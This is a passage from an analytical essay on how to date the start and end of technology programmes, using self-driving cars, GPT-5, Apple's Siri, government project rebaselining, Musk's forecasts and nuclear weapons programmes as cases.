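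Tesla's years of work on driver assistance are the most disputed. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), which draws on the company's own experience, calls trying to reach full autonomy by improving driver assistance a "false summit" (quoted in Lambert, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, 2026). Waymo argued that only a purpose-built system, made robust by driving without a human in the car, could safely reach full autonomy. If Waymo is right, an entrant could skip the driver-assistance years, and the rule would leave most of them out of Tesla's duration.

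Tesla's record counts against the strongest version of that claim. Tesla began unsupervised rides seven months before Waymo made the claim, and seven months after starting with monitored taxis. That speed would be hard to explain if its long work on driver assistance had contributed little. Waymo is also a competitor with an interest in the answer. But Waymo's claim was about safety, and the evidence against it is thinner there. Tesla told regulators of eight crashes in six months of 2025, when its Austin fleet was small and still had monitors, and it has driven far fewer unsupervised miles than Waymo. The driver-assistance years therefore belong in the time Tesla took to reach unsupervised rides, but they may not have been enough to match Waymo's safety.

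An entrant might not be able to buy what a system learns from driving with no human backup. Waymo maintains that neither simulated miles nor miles with a human supervisor can teach a system the same things. Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo executive who wrote the list of lessons, said in an interview reported in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying driverless cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. If he is right, buying a better model would save an entrant some development time but little of the time needed to prove the cars on the road.

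### When the end event moves

Waymo's duration depends on the end event too. All of the following could count as the arrival of a self-driving car.

| End event | Date | Time from early 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| The team completes ten 100-mile routes without intervention | 2010 | about 1½ years |
| A blind passenger rides alone on public roads in Austin | October 2015 | between 6½ and 7 years |
| Selected customers ride without a safety driver | summer 2019 | about 10½ years |
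| Driverless rides open to the public | October 2020 | nearly 12 years |

The 2019 date comes from Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). The passengers were a few hundred "early riders" who had signed agreements not to discuss their trips, which helps explain why the date is less well known. The later Bloomberg report in Claims Journal says that driverless rides began in late 2018. Waymo's own account fits 2019 better, since the company wrote in October 2020 that it had offered paid driverless rides for the last year.

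The 2019 rides are also the closest match for Tesla's first unsupervised rides, because both companies began with a limited service. By that measure, Waymo took about 10½ years from 2009 and Tesla took 11 to 12 from 2014. Using Waymo's public opening instead would add more than a year to its time.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks the meaning of "self-driving" has changed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, one of the reviews he writes each January of predictions he published in 2018, Brooks (2026) recalls that a self-driving car originally meant one that needed no driver, either on board or remote. People expected to own such cars and tell them where to go. The term now usually refers to a taxi service whose cars can call on remote staff when they get stuck.

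This matters for one of his own predictions. In 2018 he wrote that no driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even within a restricted area, would operate in a major American city before 2032. At the start of 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", but he did not accept that it was what people had expected, because humans were still involved. On his reading, the programme Google began in 2009 is still unfinished after almost 18 years.

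Brooks's best evidence is a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when stationary Waymo taxis blocked many junctions. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent requests faster than staff could answer them. Brooks argues that a service that needs people in this way falls short of level 4, the industry's term for a car that never needs a human to take over within its permitted area and conditions.

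There is a good case that ruling out remote advice is too strict. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) describes rides with no human driver controlling the car, either inside it or remotely. Brooks accepts that remote help, which he describes as high-level commands, is different from a driver taking back the steering wheel. A car that receives advice and then drives itself still seems to meet the original definition as he gives it. His 2018 prediction did not mention remote advice either, so ruling it out adds a condition after the service appeared.

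Brooks could reply that he left out the condition about remote help because everyone took it for granted. He also has a practical reason to care about it, because driverless taxis are expected to save money by employing fewer people, and remote staff reduce those savings. But the companies do not publish how often their cars need remote help. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to date an end event that requires little or no such help, whereas they can check when a company began carrying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel.

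Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI work, uses an even stricter definition. In an interview quoted in Strange Cosmos' *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, he says he usually means self-driving at a scale where people no longer need a driving licence. Neither company has reached that point. The older idea of a self-driving car that people can own may be closer. Tesla said in November 2026 that it was inviting selected customers to buy Cybercabs for private use, though it was unclear how those cars would meet federal safety standards.

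## Restarts and false starts

A programme can build on its own earlier attempts as well as on work from other organisations. OpenAI released its language model GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, reportedly after an attempt that fell short. GPT-5 took between about five and about 29 months, depending on which event is counted as the start.

### Dating GPT-5

OpenAI itself has given only a few dates. The company released GPT-4 in March 2023. The following month its chief executive, Sam Altman, denied that it was already training GPT-5. Gizmodo quoted him as saying, "We are not, and won't for some time." In May 2023 he told the US Senate under oath that OpenAI had no plans to start within six months. A year later OpenAI (2024) announced that it had recently begun training its "next frontier model", which it did not name. It released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that Altman had already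 said GPT-4.5 was the model OpenAI called Orion internally.

Most of the other dates come from reporters. Seetharaman (2024) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* that the GPT-5 project, code-named Orion, was more than 18 months old. By her account, OpenAI began a training run in mid-2023 partly to test a new design for Orion. The run went so slowly that a full-sized one looked likely to take too long and cost too much. Researchers adjusted the design, looked for better data and tried a couple of smaller runs in early 2024. In May they decided to attempt another large run, which they expected to last until November. They discovered only after it had started that their data was less varied than they had thought. At best, Orion outperformed OpenAI's existing models, but not by enough to justify the cost of running it.

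| Start event | Date | Basis | Time to GPT-5's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | March 2023 | company announcement | nearly 29 months |
| First run to test Orion's design | mid-2023 | newspaper report | about 25 months |
| Smaller runs with better data | early 2024 | newspaper report | about 18 months |
| Next large training run | May 2024 | company announcement and newspaper report | about 14 months |
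| OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | company announcement | just over 5 months |

In *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*, Goldman (2025) used the earliest of these dates when she described the model as "some two years in the making". Counting from one release to the next measures how long customers waited, but it probably slightly overstates how long the work took, since Altman said a month after GPT-4's release that OpenAI was not yet training its successor.

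The five-month figure is much too short. Two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Altman outlined GPT-5 as a system that would combine several of the company's technologies, including o3, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI had presented o3 in December 2024, so some of the work that went into GPT-5 predates the start date in the table. OpenAI has not said when it began building the version that succeeded. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* gives the main model's knowledge cutoff as 30 September 2024, so OpenAI finished training it after that date, but the cutoff does not show when training began.

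Mid-2023 is the best available start date for measuring total duration, although it depends on one newspaper's sources. It seems to conflict with what Altman told the Senate, but both accounts could be accurate if the run tested a design and OpenAI never expected it to produce the finished model. A programme normally begins before its final training run.

Another report would move the start back further, to late 2022. Victor and Holmes reported in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback* that engineers began a model called Arrakis then to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, and that OpenAI had scrapped its launch by mid-2023. Seetharaman uses the same name for the mid-2023 test of Orion's design. If Arrakis was the first attempt at GPT-5 all along, the programme took about 32 months. But making a chatbot cheaper to run is a different goal from making a much more capable one,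 so late 2022 should not be used as the start date unless better evidence appears.

Whether Orion was a false start depends on what OpenAI wanted from it. If the company intended Orion to be GPT-5, it abandoned the attempt and released the result under a lesser name. OpenAI has confirmed that Orion became GPT-4.5, but the claim that OpenAI meant it to be GPT-5 comes from the press. The company has not described the model as a failure. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, called it proof that OpenAI could keep making progress with larger models, according to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*. The price fits the press account better. Fortune reported that GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, an earlier model, and that OpenAI was unsure whether to keep offering it to outside developers.

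### Apple's rebuilt Siri

The change of design in Apple's attempt to improve Siri, its voice assistant, is better documented. On 10 June 2024 Apple (2024) announced that Siri would be able to understand what was on a user's screen, draw on personal information such as messages and emails, and take actions across apps. It said some features would arrive over the following year.

Apple began the work before its 2024 announcement. In a June 2025 interview for *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025), Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that a first version of the design, V1, was already working shortly before the announcement, and that Apple had expected to release it by December or, failing that, by spring. Apple was also developing a more complete design, V2.

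On 7 March 2025 Apple admitted that the features would take longer than it had thought (iClarified, *Apple Officially Delays More Personalized Siri*, 2025). A week later Willison (*Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, 2025) quoted a Bloomberg report that Siri's head, Robby Walker, had told staff the technology worked properly only between two-thirds and 80% of the time. Federighi told Ulanoff that Apple realised that spring that V1 would never be good enough, and switched to V2.

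Apple then brought in Google as a supplier. In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, published by Google (2026), the companies said that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Gemini models. A month later eWeek's *New Siri Delayed Again as Apple Preps Broader AI Changes* (2026) relayed a report that the new Siri would miss its expected March release. Apple presented it as "Siri AI" on 8 June and released it on 14 September.

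| Start event | Date | Time to the September 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Apple announces the features | 10 June 2024 | 27 months |
| Apple switches to V2 | spring 2025 | about a year and a half |
| Apple and Google announce their agreement | 12 January 2026 | 8 months |
| Apple presents Siri AI | 8 June 2026 | 3 months |

Since V1 was already working in June 2024, even 27 months is less than the total clock. Apple has not said when it began.

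The September release is a reasonable end event, but a limited one. Apple released Siri AI as a beta, a version still in testing, and only for devices set to English. In June Apple (2026) had said that Siri AI would not initially be available on iPhones in the European Union, or on any device in China. Support for Japanese came six weeks later, in an update that ケータイ Watch's *アップル、日本語対応の「Siri AI」提供開始* (2026) dates to 26 October. Apple was still adding to the assistant in mid-November. *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026) describes a test version that could use health data and the full text of web pages.

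### Does a restart continue the old programme?

Four questions help settle whether a restart continued an existing programme or began a new one: did the goal stay the same, did the same people do the work, did they reuse code or data, and did the funding continue?

The goal matters most, because it defines the programme. Apple clearly kept the same core goal for Siri. In 2024 its examples included finding a podcast that a friend had recommended in a text or an email, and in 2026 they included finding a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message. Axios (2026) also found that Apple's first demonstrations largely followed the approach it had outlined two years earlier. The goal did expand, since Federighi told Ulanoff in 2025 that building a chatbot had never been the aim, yet Siri AI has its own app where users can return to past conversations. But the features Apple promised in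 2024 remained central to the product.

GPT-5 is harder to judge because a version number is not a technical goal. Altman said in 2024 that OpenAI had considered giving the name GPT-5 to o1, the reasoning model it released that September. GPT-5 would then have arrived 18 months after GPT-4 instead of nearly 29, with no difference in the work. If the goal was a large advance on GPT-4, it stayed the same, but if the goal was to get that advance by training a bigger model on more data, OpenAI changed it. The *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chooses between them.

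Neither company kept exactly the same people. Federighi ran Apple's software throughout, but by June 2026 Mike Rockwell was head of Siri engineering, and he presented the new version (MediaPost, *Apple Announces 'Siri AI' Based On Google Collaboration*, 2026). Seetharaman reported departures and changes of leadership at OpenAI, but nobody outside the company knows how many of Orion's developers went on to work on GPT-5. Staff also come and go in programmes that never restart, and over ten years almost any programme would fail a comparison between its first team and its last. A fair test therefore compares the teams just before and just after the change.

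Apple has given two different impressions of how much of its earlier Siri work it reused. In 2025 Federighi denied that V2 meant starting again and said that V1 was "sort of half" of it. In 2026 Apple described Siri as "rebuilt from the ground up". Both could be true, since Apple adopted Gemini-based models in between. But Federighi was explaining a delay, and the later phrase came from a press release for a new product. The earlier description is more useful for dating because it specifies how much of the old design survived.

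OpenAI probably did not build GPT-5 directly on Orion. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025) says the model brings together work on GPT-4o, reasoning models, agents and mathematics, but does not list GPT-4.5. Developers also paid far less to use GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. OpenAI could still have reused Orion's data or used Orion to help train GPT-5, but it has not disclosed enough about its methods to tell.

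Funding appears to have continued in both cases, and neither company has announced a pause, so their active and total clocks are the same as far as outsiders can tell. India's nuclear weapons programme stopped for years, so its active clock is shorter than its total clock.

A restart can pass some of these tests and fail others, and how much that matters depends on the question. When measuring how long an organisation took, attempts count as one programme if the organisation kept pursuing the same goal, even if an earlier attempt left nothing behind. Otherwise, a company that threw away all its work would get a shorter measured duration than one that saved half of it, although both spent those years on the goal. A pause does not start a new programme either.

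People and reused work matter more for estimating how long another attempt would take. Apple needed about a year and a half after switching to V2, but it already had half of the design and had been developing the rest alongside V1, so a company starting from nothing should not expect to finish as quickly.

The total time for Siri is at least 27 months. For GPT-5, it is about 25 months if the goal was a large advance on GPT-4. If the goal was the particular system that OpenAI released, the total time is unknown.

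### How failed attempts add to the expected time

A simple model shows how much time the last-restart clock can leave out. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, regardless of earlier attempts. A successful attempt lasts $L$ years and a failed one lasts $F$ years. After each failure, the organisation immediately starts a new attempt, until one succeeds.

Let $T$ be the expected total time from the start of an attempt. With probability $p$ the attempt succeeds and takes $L$ years. Otherwise the organisation loses $F$ years and is back where it began, with another $T$ years to expect. So

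$$T = pL + (1-p)(F + T).$$

Collecting the terms in $T$ on one side and dividing by $p$ gives

$$T = L + F\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, an average of $(1-p)/p$ attempts fail before one succeeds. Suppose one attempt in three succeeds, a successful attempt takes three years and a failed one takes two. The two failures expected on average add four years, so the programme takes an average of seven years from the start of the first attempt, but always three from the last restart.

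| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average number of failures | Average total clock | Last-restart clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 5 years | 3 years |
| 1 in 3 | 2 | 7 years | 3 years |
| 1 in 5 | 4 | 11 years | 3 years |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 21 years | 3 years |

The last column never changes, so a forecaster who sees only last-restart durations cannot tell an easy goal from one that people usually fail to reach. The total clock does reflect difficulty, but it combines how often attempts fail with how long a successful one takes, and a forecaster may want to know these separately.

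If one attempt in three succeeds, someone about to begin an attempt should expect success to take seven years, including any failed attempts. The three-year figure applies only to an attempt already known to succeed, and nobody knows that at the start. An attempt lasts two years and four months on average, which is less than three years because most attempts fail and failures end sooner.

Programmes vary widely around the seven-year average. A third succeed at the first attempt and take three years, and more than half finish within five. But 30% fail at least three times and take nine years or more. An organisation that can afford only one attempt should not plan on seven years, because it has a one-in-three chance of finishing in three years and otherwise never finishes.

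If the organisation waits a year after each failure before trying again, the total clock averages nine years and the active clock still averages seven.

### When one attempt affects the next

In the model, a failure changes nothing about the next attempt, so an organisation that has failed twice would still expect to need another seven years, making eleven in all. That is usually too pessimistic if the organisation has learned from its failures.

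Suppose instead that the first attempt has a one in three chance of succeeding, the second has a two in three chance, and the third is certain to succeed. The lengths stay the same. At the beginning, the organisation should expect to take about 4.8 years. After one failure it should expect another 3.7, and after two failures exactly three. A programme that fails twice and then succeeds has a total clock of seven years. That would be too long a forecast for someone who starts with its lessons, who needs only three years. It would also be too long for a newcomer without them, who should expect 4.8, because the programme was unlucky to fail twice.

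The reported history of Orion suggests that learning can be slower than this. After the mid-2023 run, researchers concluded that they needed more varied data, and they collected some. The large run in 2024 still suffered from a lack of variety, a problem that had not shown up in the smaller runs. OpenAI had learned what was wrong but not how much data would fix it. Apple's failure seems to have been more useful, at least by Federighi's account, since much of V1 went into its replacement.

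Failures can also be a reason to expect a longer wait, because they are evidence that the goal is hard. This is true even if the organisation gets no better or worse between attempts. Suppose that half of all programmes have easy goals, where two attempts in three succeed, and half have hard goals, where one in three does. With the same attempt lengths as before, easy goals take four years on average and hard ones take seven. A forecaster who cannot tell which kind of goal a new programme has should expect it to take 5.5 years. After one failure, the goal is twice as likely to be hard as easy, and the expected remaining time rises to six years. After two failures, it rises to 6.4 years.

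A record of failures can raise or lower a forecast, so a forecaster needs to know what the organisation found out and whether it could act on it, as well as how many times it tried. The forecast should be lower if the failed attempt revealed a specific fault that the new one avoids, and higher if the organisation is trying much the same thing again.

### Time since the first attempt and time since the latest one

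Medical statisticians face a similar problem with events that can happen to the same person several times, such as hospital admissions. They can measure total time, which runs continuously from the start of observation, or gap time, which resets to zero after each event.

The same methods can describe repeated attempts at a technical goal, with each attempt as a separate entry in the data. The two attempts in the invented programme described earlier would have these entries, with gap time restarting at the beginning of each attempt so that the pause in 2016 is left out:

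| Attempt | Total time | Gap time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to the end of 2015 | year 0 to year 6 | year 0 to year 6 | failure |
| 2017 to the end of 2022 | year 7 to year 13 | year 0 to year 6 | success |

Both columns come from the same dates, but they lead to different comparisons. A hazard model, which Bento and colleagues used for energy technologies, can estimate an attempt's chance of success in each year. If it uses total time, the model compares the third year of the 2017 attempt with the tenth year of other programmes. If it uses gap time, it compares that year with the third year of other attempts, however long ago their programmes began.

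Total time is the better choice if success depends mainly on things that improve whether or not the organisation restarts. For example, a company that began training a large model in 2023 and started again in 2025 would have better chips the second time, even if it had learned nothing. Gap time is better if every attempt has to go through the same stages of design, construction and testing. Most programmes probably involve some of both, so an analyst can measure each attempt in gap time and include the years since the first attempt as a separate influence on its chances of success.

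The analyst can also estimate separate success rates for first, second and third attempts. If second attempts succeed more often than first attempts, organisations may be learning from their failures. But the comparison is biased, because only programmes that failed at the first attempt make a second, and these tend to have harder goals. The measured success rate could therefore stay flat or fall even if learning raised every organisation's chances.

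Statisticians deal with this by giving each programme its own level of difficulty, which they cannot observe directly but can estimate from its repeated results. They call this frailty, a term from research on population mortality. The method also accounts for the fact that five attempts by one company provide less information for a forecast than single attempts by five companies. However, it requires data on many programmes, including several with more than one attempt. GPT-5 and Siri are far too few, and both eventually reached a release.

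The data also have to include failed attempts, with their own start and end dates. An analyst who has only the date of each programme's last restart can work out how long successful attempts lasted, but cannot estimate how often attempts fail or whether organisations get better at them.

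## Resetting the baseline after a delay

Governments usually judge large projects against a baseline, a recorded plan with dates, costs and performance targets. When a project falls far behind, officials can rebaseline it, which means replacing the old plan with a new one. They then measure delay against the new plan, so a project that is years late under the old plan can count as on schedule again, even though it has taken just as long.

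### What a baseline records

*Defense Acquisitions* (2005), from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains the Department of Defense's detailed rules for baselines. The department sets a baseline when a major weapon programme begins, and the schedule must include at least the expected dates of the programme's start, main decisions and first operational use. Officials approve a new baseline when work on the technology begins (Milestone A), when full development begins (Milestone B) and when production begins (Milestone C). The first full estimate usually comes at Milestone B.

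Officials can also replace a baseline between milestones if they restructure the programme, if its requirements change, or if its cost or schedule slips beyond set limits, so a long enough delay can itself justify a new schedule.

When GAO examined the system, the department's main comparison for Congress was between each programme's current unit cost and its latest baseline. GAO objected that a new baseline "resets the measurement of cost growth to zero". It recalculated the growth from the first baseline, with inflation removed:

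| Programme | Change in unit cost since latest baseline | Change since first baseline |
|---|---|---|
| F/A-22 fighter | −0.3% over 4 months | +72% over 143 months |
| H-1 helicopter upgrades | −1% over 20 months | +102% over 87 months |
| V-22 aircraft | +6% over 20 months | +132% over 212 months |
| Javelin anti-tank missile | +4% over 34 months | +208% over 174 months |

The department had rebaselined the F/A-22 14 times since 1992. It also gave Congress a cumulative history of costs, but did not adjust it for inflation, which made real growth hard to see. GAO picked these programmes as examples, so they are not typical, but 49 of the 81 programmes reported in 2003 had been rebaselined more than once.

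### How often agencies reset IT projects

GAO's *Information Technology* (2008) also covered civilian agencies. It surveyed a random sample of 180 of the federal government's 778 major IT projects and received answers for almost all of the sample. GAO estimated that agencies had rebaselined 48% of the projects, give or take 11 percentage points. Agencies had reset about half of the rebaselined projects at least twice, and 11% of them at least four times. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had rebaselined one project, a system for certifying rental assistance, seven times.

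These figures probably understate how often a project gets a new baseline over its whole life, because the survey covered projects still receiving money. Some had only recently begun and could get a new baseline later.

GAO also asked why agencies had made the most recent change, and allowed more than one answer.

| Reason for the latest reset | Share of rebaselined projects |
|---|---|
| Change in requirements, objectives or scope | 55% |
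| Change in funding | 44% |
| Original baseline was inaccurate | 14% |
| Overruns due to the project's own performance | 4% |
| Overruns due to a contractor's performance | 4% |
| Other | 41% |

The table is better evidence of how agencies justify resets than of why the projects were late, because agencies supplied the reasons themselves and few managers would want to list their own performance. A change in scope can also be a response to a delay rather than its cause, for example when a late project drops features.

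GAO listed five projects it had already reviewed in detail, and their completion dates had slipped by 2.2 to 9.3 years. The longest delay was in an aviation authority system to improve satellite navigation, whose completion date moved from August 1999 to December 2008. GAO accepted that agencies can have valid reasons for setting a new baseline, but warned that they can also use one to mask delays. None of the 24 agencies had a policy that fully described how to develop a new baseline, and 13 did not require anyone to validate it.

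### The James Webb Space Telescope

NASA launched the James Webb Space Telescope on 25 December 2021. How late it was depends on which NASA plan is the baseline.

| Plan | Planned launch | Delay by December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Original target | 2007 | about 14 years |
| First formal baseline, 2009 | June 2014 | 7½ years |
| Revised baseline, 2011 | October 2018 | 3 years 2 months |
| Revised baseline, June 2018 | March 2021 | 9 months |
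| Revised target, July 2020 | 31 October 2021 | 8 weeks |

*NASA's major projects busting budgets, schedules* (Associated Press, 2019) reports the 2007 target and early cost estimates as low as $1 billion. GAO leaves that target out when it judges whether NASA met its commitments, because NASA had not yet made a formal one. In 2021 GAO counted a delay of more than seven years from the 2009 baseline, with the cost almost doubling to $9.7 billion. A forecaster who wants to know how early targets for a space telescope compare with the outcome should still use 2007, because a new project's first target also comes before any formal commitment.

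A GAO summary from December 2014, reproduced in SatNews' *James Webb Space Telescope…GAO Is Number Crunching For Most Complex + Expensive Projects* (2014), shows the effect of a reset. Under the 2009 baseline, the telescope should have been in space for six months by then. But its managers reported that they were on schedule, because NASA had moved the launch to October 2018. This was true of the current plan, but someone who read only that statement would not have known that the telescope was more than four years behind the 2009 baseline.

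NASA had good reasons to move the launch to March 2021. According to GAO, the new date allowed for known technical problems and added time for unexpected ones. Even that was too optimistic, and by early 2020 GAO was reporting that, by NASA's own analysis, a March 2021 launch was unlikely. NASA was trying to launch the same large infrared observatory throughout, so the later dates mostly reflect how long the work took rather than a change of goal.

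### Testing cost against two baselines

Congress has tried to stop resets from hiding cost growth. The Nunn–McCurdy Act, first passed in 1982, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when the unit cost of a major weapon rises too far. For years, the test used only the latest baseline. In a 2006 law, Congress added a test against the original one, so that the Pentagon could no longer avoid a breach simply by rebaselining. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016) sets out the thresholds:

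| Type of breach | Rise over current baseline | Rise over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

A programme has a significant or critical breach if it passes either threshold for that level. Suppose a missile's unit cost rises by 13% four times, and officials reset the baseline after each rise. No single rise reaches 15%, so the missile would never breach the older test. Measured from the original baseline, its cost is up 44% after the third rise, a significant breach, and 63% after the fourth, a critical breach. When the test against the original baseline took effect, the Pentagon had to reclassify 11 programmes as having significant breaches.

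After a critical breach, the law presumes that the Pentagon will cancel the programme unless the defence secretary certifies that it should continue, on grounds that include national security. If the programme continues, the Pentagon must generally withdraw its most recent milestone approval, restructure the programme and approve it again.

The remedy covers only cost, so a programme can be years late without a breach as long as its unit cost stays under the thresholds. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2015 would have required reports to Congress when a Department of Homeland Security programme slipped by 180 or 365 days. The Pentagon can also revise the original baseline after a critical breach, so a historian who wants to measure the full delay has to keep a copy of the first plan.

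### Sentinel's second approval

The US Air Force went through this process with Sentinel, the nuclear missile that will replace the Minuteman III. Losey (2026) recounts in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* that the Pentagon gave the programme Milestone B approval in September 2020, when it expected the programme to cost about $77.7 billion and the missile to be ready for first use in 2029. In January 2024 the Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach. That July the Pentagon certified that Sentinel should continue, at an estimated cost of $140.9 billion, but withdrew its Milestone B approval.

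The Pentagon also withdrew the related baselines, according to GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026). The Air Force is still developing the Sentinel missile while it prepares a new plan, and aims for a new Milestone B decision by the end of 2026. *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reported on 5 December that the decision was close, but the Pentagon had not yet made it. Until it does, delay can be measured only against the old plan. GAO puts the first flight in March 2028, about four years late, and the Air Force now expects the missile to be ready for first use in the early 2030s.

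A second approval will also create a second possible start date. Suppose the Pentagon approves Sentinel again in December 2026 and the missile is ready at the end of 2032, a date chosen only for illustration. Development would have taken more than 12 years from the first approval but six from the second. The 2020 plan allowed about nine, so counting from the second approval would make the programme look three years faster than planned even though it finished three years late.

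### When a new baseline is justified

Sentinel is also a good argument for resetting the baseline. The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman's infrastructure, but found that a lot of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 it decided to build new silos instead. It plans 450 of them and may have to buy land for 120 (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). A manager cannot use a schedule for refurbishing old silos to judge whether construction of new ones is on time. GAO accepts in its guidance that a baseline can stop being useful when the scope changes significantly, or when a project is so far off its plan that the difference means little. A team that has already missed its deadline by four years also needs a new date to work towards.

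However, the reason for the change matters. The Air Force still wants a new missile force to replace the old one, as it did in 2020. It changed the method because it had been wrong about the silos, and the original baseline is meant to reveal mistakes of that kind. By contrast, managers of Secure Flight, a Transportation Security Administration passenger-screening programme in GAO's IT survey, attributed its reset partly to requirements added after members of Congress raised concerns about privacy and security. The first schedule was for a smaller job, so it would be unfair to treat all of the extra time as a forecasting error.

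Neither case is a reason to discard the original baseline. As with construction budgets, an organisation can keep both baselines, using the current one to manage the work and the original to judge the decision to begin. By 2008 the White House budget office was asking agencies for the costs and milestones in both. Each reset also needs a dated explanation, so that readers can distinguish delays caused by added work from delays caused by slow work.

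Someone still has to check those explanations, because adjusting for scope can remove too much. By the end of 2002, the unit cost of the Comanche helicopter had risen by 62% in 27 months. The Pentagon excluded the part of the increase it blamed on restructuring the programme and buying 561 fewer helicopters, and reported a rise of 18%, below the threshold for a critical breach. Buying fewer helicopters does raise the cost of each one, since the development costs are spread over a smaller number. But Congress had asked what each helicopter would cost, and that had risen by the full 62%. With both figures and the reason for the difference, Congress could have decided how much of the rise to excuse.

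### Predictions that something is two years away

Public predictions rarely have an official baseline, but the date of the prediction can serve as one. If someone says that something is two years away, the deadline is two years from the day they said it, regardless of when the programme began.

Elon Musk's forecasts for Tesla show the effect of replacing an old deadline with a new one. He told Fortune in December 2015 that Tesla would have complete autonomy in about two years. He gave later forecasts at a TED conference in 2017, at an investor event in 2019 and on calls with investors in 2022 and 2025. The table compares each forecast with the date of Tesla's first unsupervised rides, 22 January 2026. The last column gives the actual wait divided by the predicted wait.

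| Forecast made | What Musk expected | Deadline | Late by at least | Actual wait ÷ predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | December 2017 | 8 years | 5.0 |
| April 2017 | Owners able to sleep while the car drives, in about two years | April 2019 | 6¾ years | 4.4 |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis the next year | end of 2020 | 5 years | 4.0 |
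| January 2022 | Self-driving safer than a human that year | end of 2022 | 3 years | 4.3 |
| October 2025 | No safety staff in large parts of Austin by the end of the year | end of 2025 | 3 weeks | 1.3 |

The comparison is generous to Musk because Tesla began with a few cars in one city, much less than most of these forecasts described.

Musk was three weeks out by his latest forecast but eight years out by his first. The delays get shorter partly because each deadline is closer to the event, which would happen even if his judgement never improved. The last column is more informative because it shows that from 2015 to 2022, the wait was consistently four to five times as long as he predicted, so he was repeating much the same error over shorter periods. He came close only in October 2025, when Tesla was already running taxis with monitors.

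NASA's plans for the Webb telescope became more accurate with each reset by this measure. The telescope took more than twice as long as planned from the 2009 baseline, nearly one and a half times as long from the 2011 baseline, and about a quarter longer from the June 2018 one. But the resets also hid the earlier delay from anyone who looked only at the current plan.

Musk doesn't deserve criticism simply for changing his forecasts. People should update a prediction when they learn something, and a better one deserves credit. But the new prediction is a separate forecast with its own start date, and the old one still counts. Otherwise, someone who said "next year" every year for ten years would have a perfect record once the event happened, despite being wrong nine times. Those nine misses are not independent evidence, since they probably come from one mistaken belief. Repeating the same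 deadline several times in a year also adds little. A fair score includes every distinct forecast but allows for the fact that some reflect the same belief.

Each forecast also has to be judged by its own wording. Musk's goal in 2015 was complete autonomy, while his goal in October 2025 was to remove the safety staff from large parts of one city. Meeting the narrower goal would not mean he had met the broader one. Tesla still does not have a million robotaxis, so the 2019 forecast is nearly six years overdue, and its final delay is unknown.

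## Start rules and unfinished programmes: the nuclear weapons data

A government that builds nuclear weapons in secret publishes no baseline, so outsiders have to work out when it began. Political scientists need those dates to study why countries seek the bomb and how long they take. They can't compare countries if every historian dates the start differently, so they have written explicit rules. Researchers have applied different rules to the same countries, and some of their lists include programmes that failed, unlike Bento and Wilson's sample of energy technologies.

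### What each rule treats as the beginning

In *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, Jo and Gartzke (2006) date a programme from the year the country's highest decision maker authorised it to the year the highest decision maker stopped it. For countries that never declared a programme, they use the year nuclear activity noticeably increased as the start date. Nuclear activity includes building or buying reactors and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, but not small research reactors. They adopted these rules to make their dating less subjective.

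The rule excludes much early work. President Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee after Albert Einstein wrote to him in 1939, but Jo and Gartzke start the American programme on 19 January 1942, when he authorised a plan to develop the weapon. French physicists obtained a patent describing a nuclear explosive in May 1939. France's leaders did not know at the time that such a weapon might be possible, and its programme starts in December 1954, when the prime minister authorised it.

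Ecdat's *Nations with nuclear weapons*, a data set for the statistical language R, dates each programme from the country's "substantive commitment" to getting the bomb. According to its documentation, these start dates are more controversial than the rest of the data. Many mark a war or a crisis. India's is 21 November 1962, the end of its war with China, and Israel's is the end of its first war with its Arab neighbours in 1949. North Korea's is 1 January 1980, chosen "for lack of something better".

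Dating a programme's start by its motive is risky if researchers then use the dates to study motives. Mishra and Phan (2025), in *The Trajectory of India's Nuclear Weapons Development Program*, ask how much China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, influenced India's decision to develop nuclear weapons. Dating the start of India's programme to 1962 assumes that the commitment came before the test.

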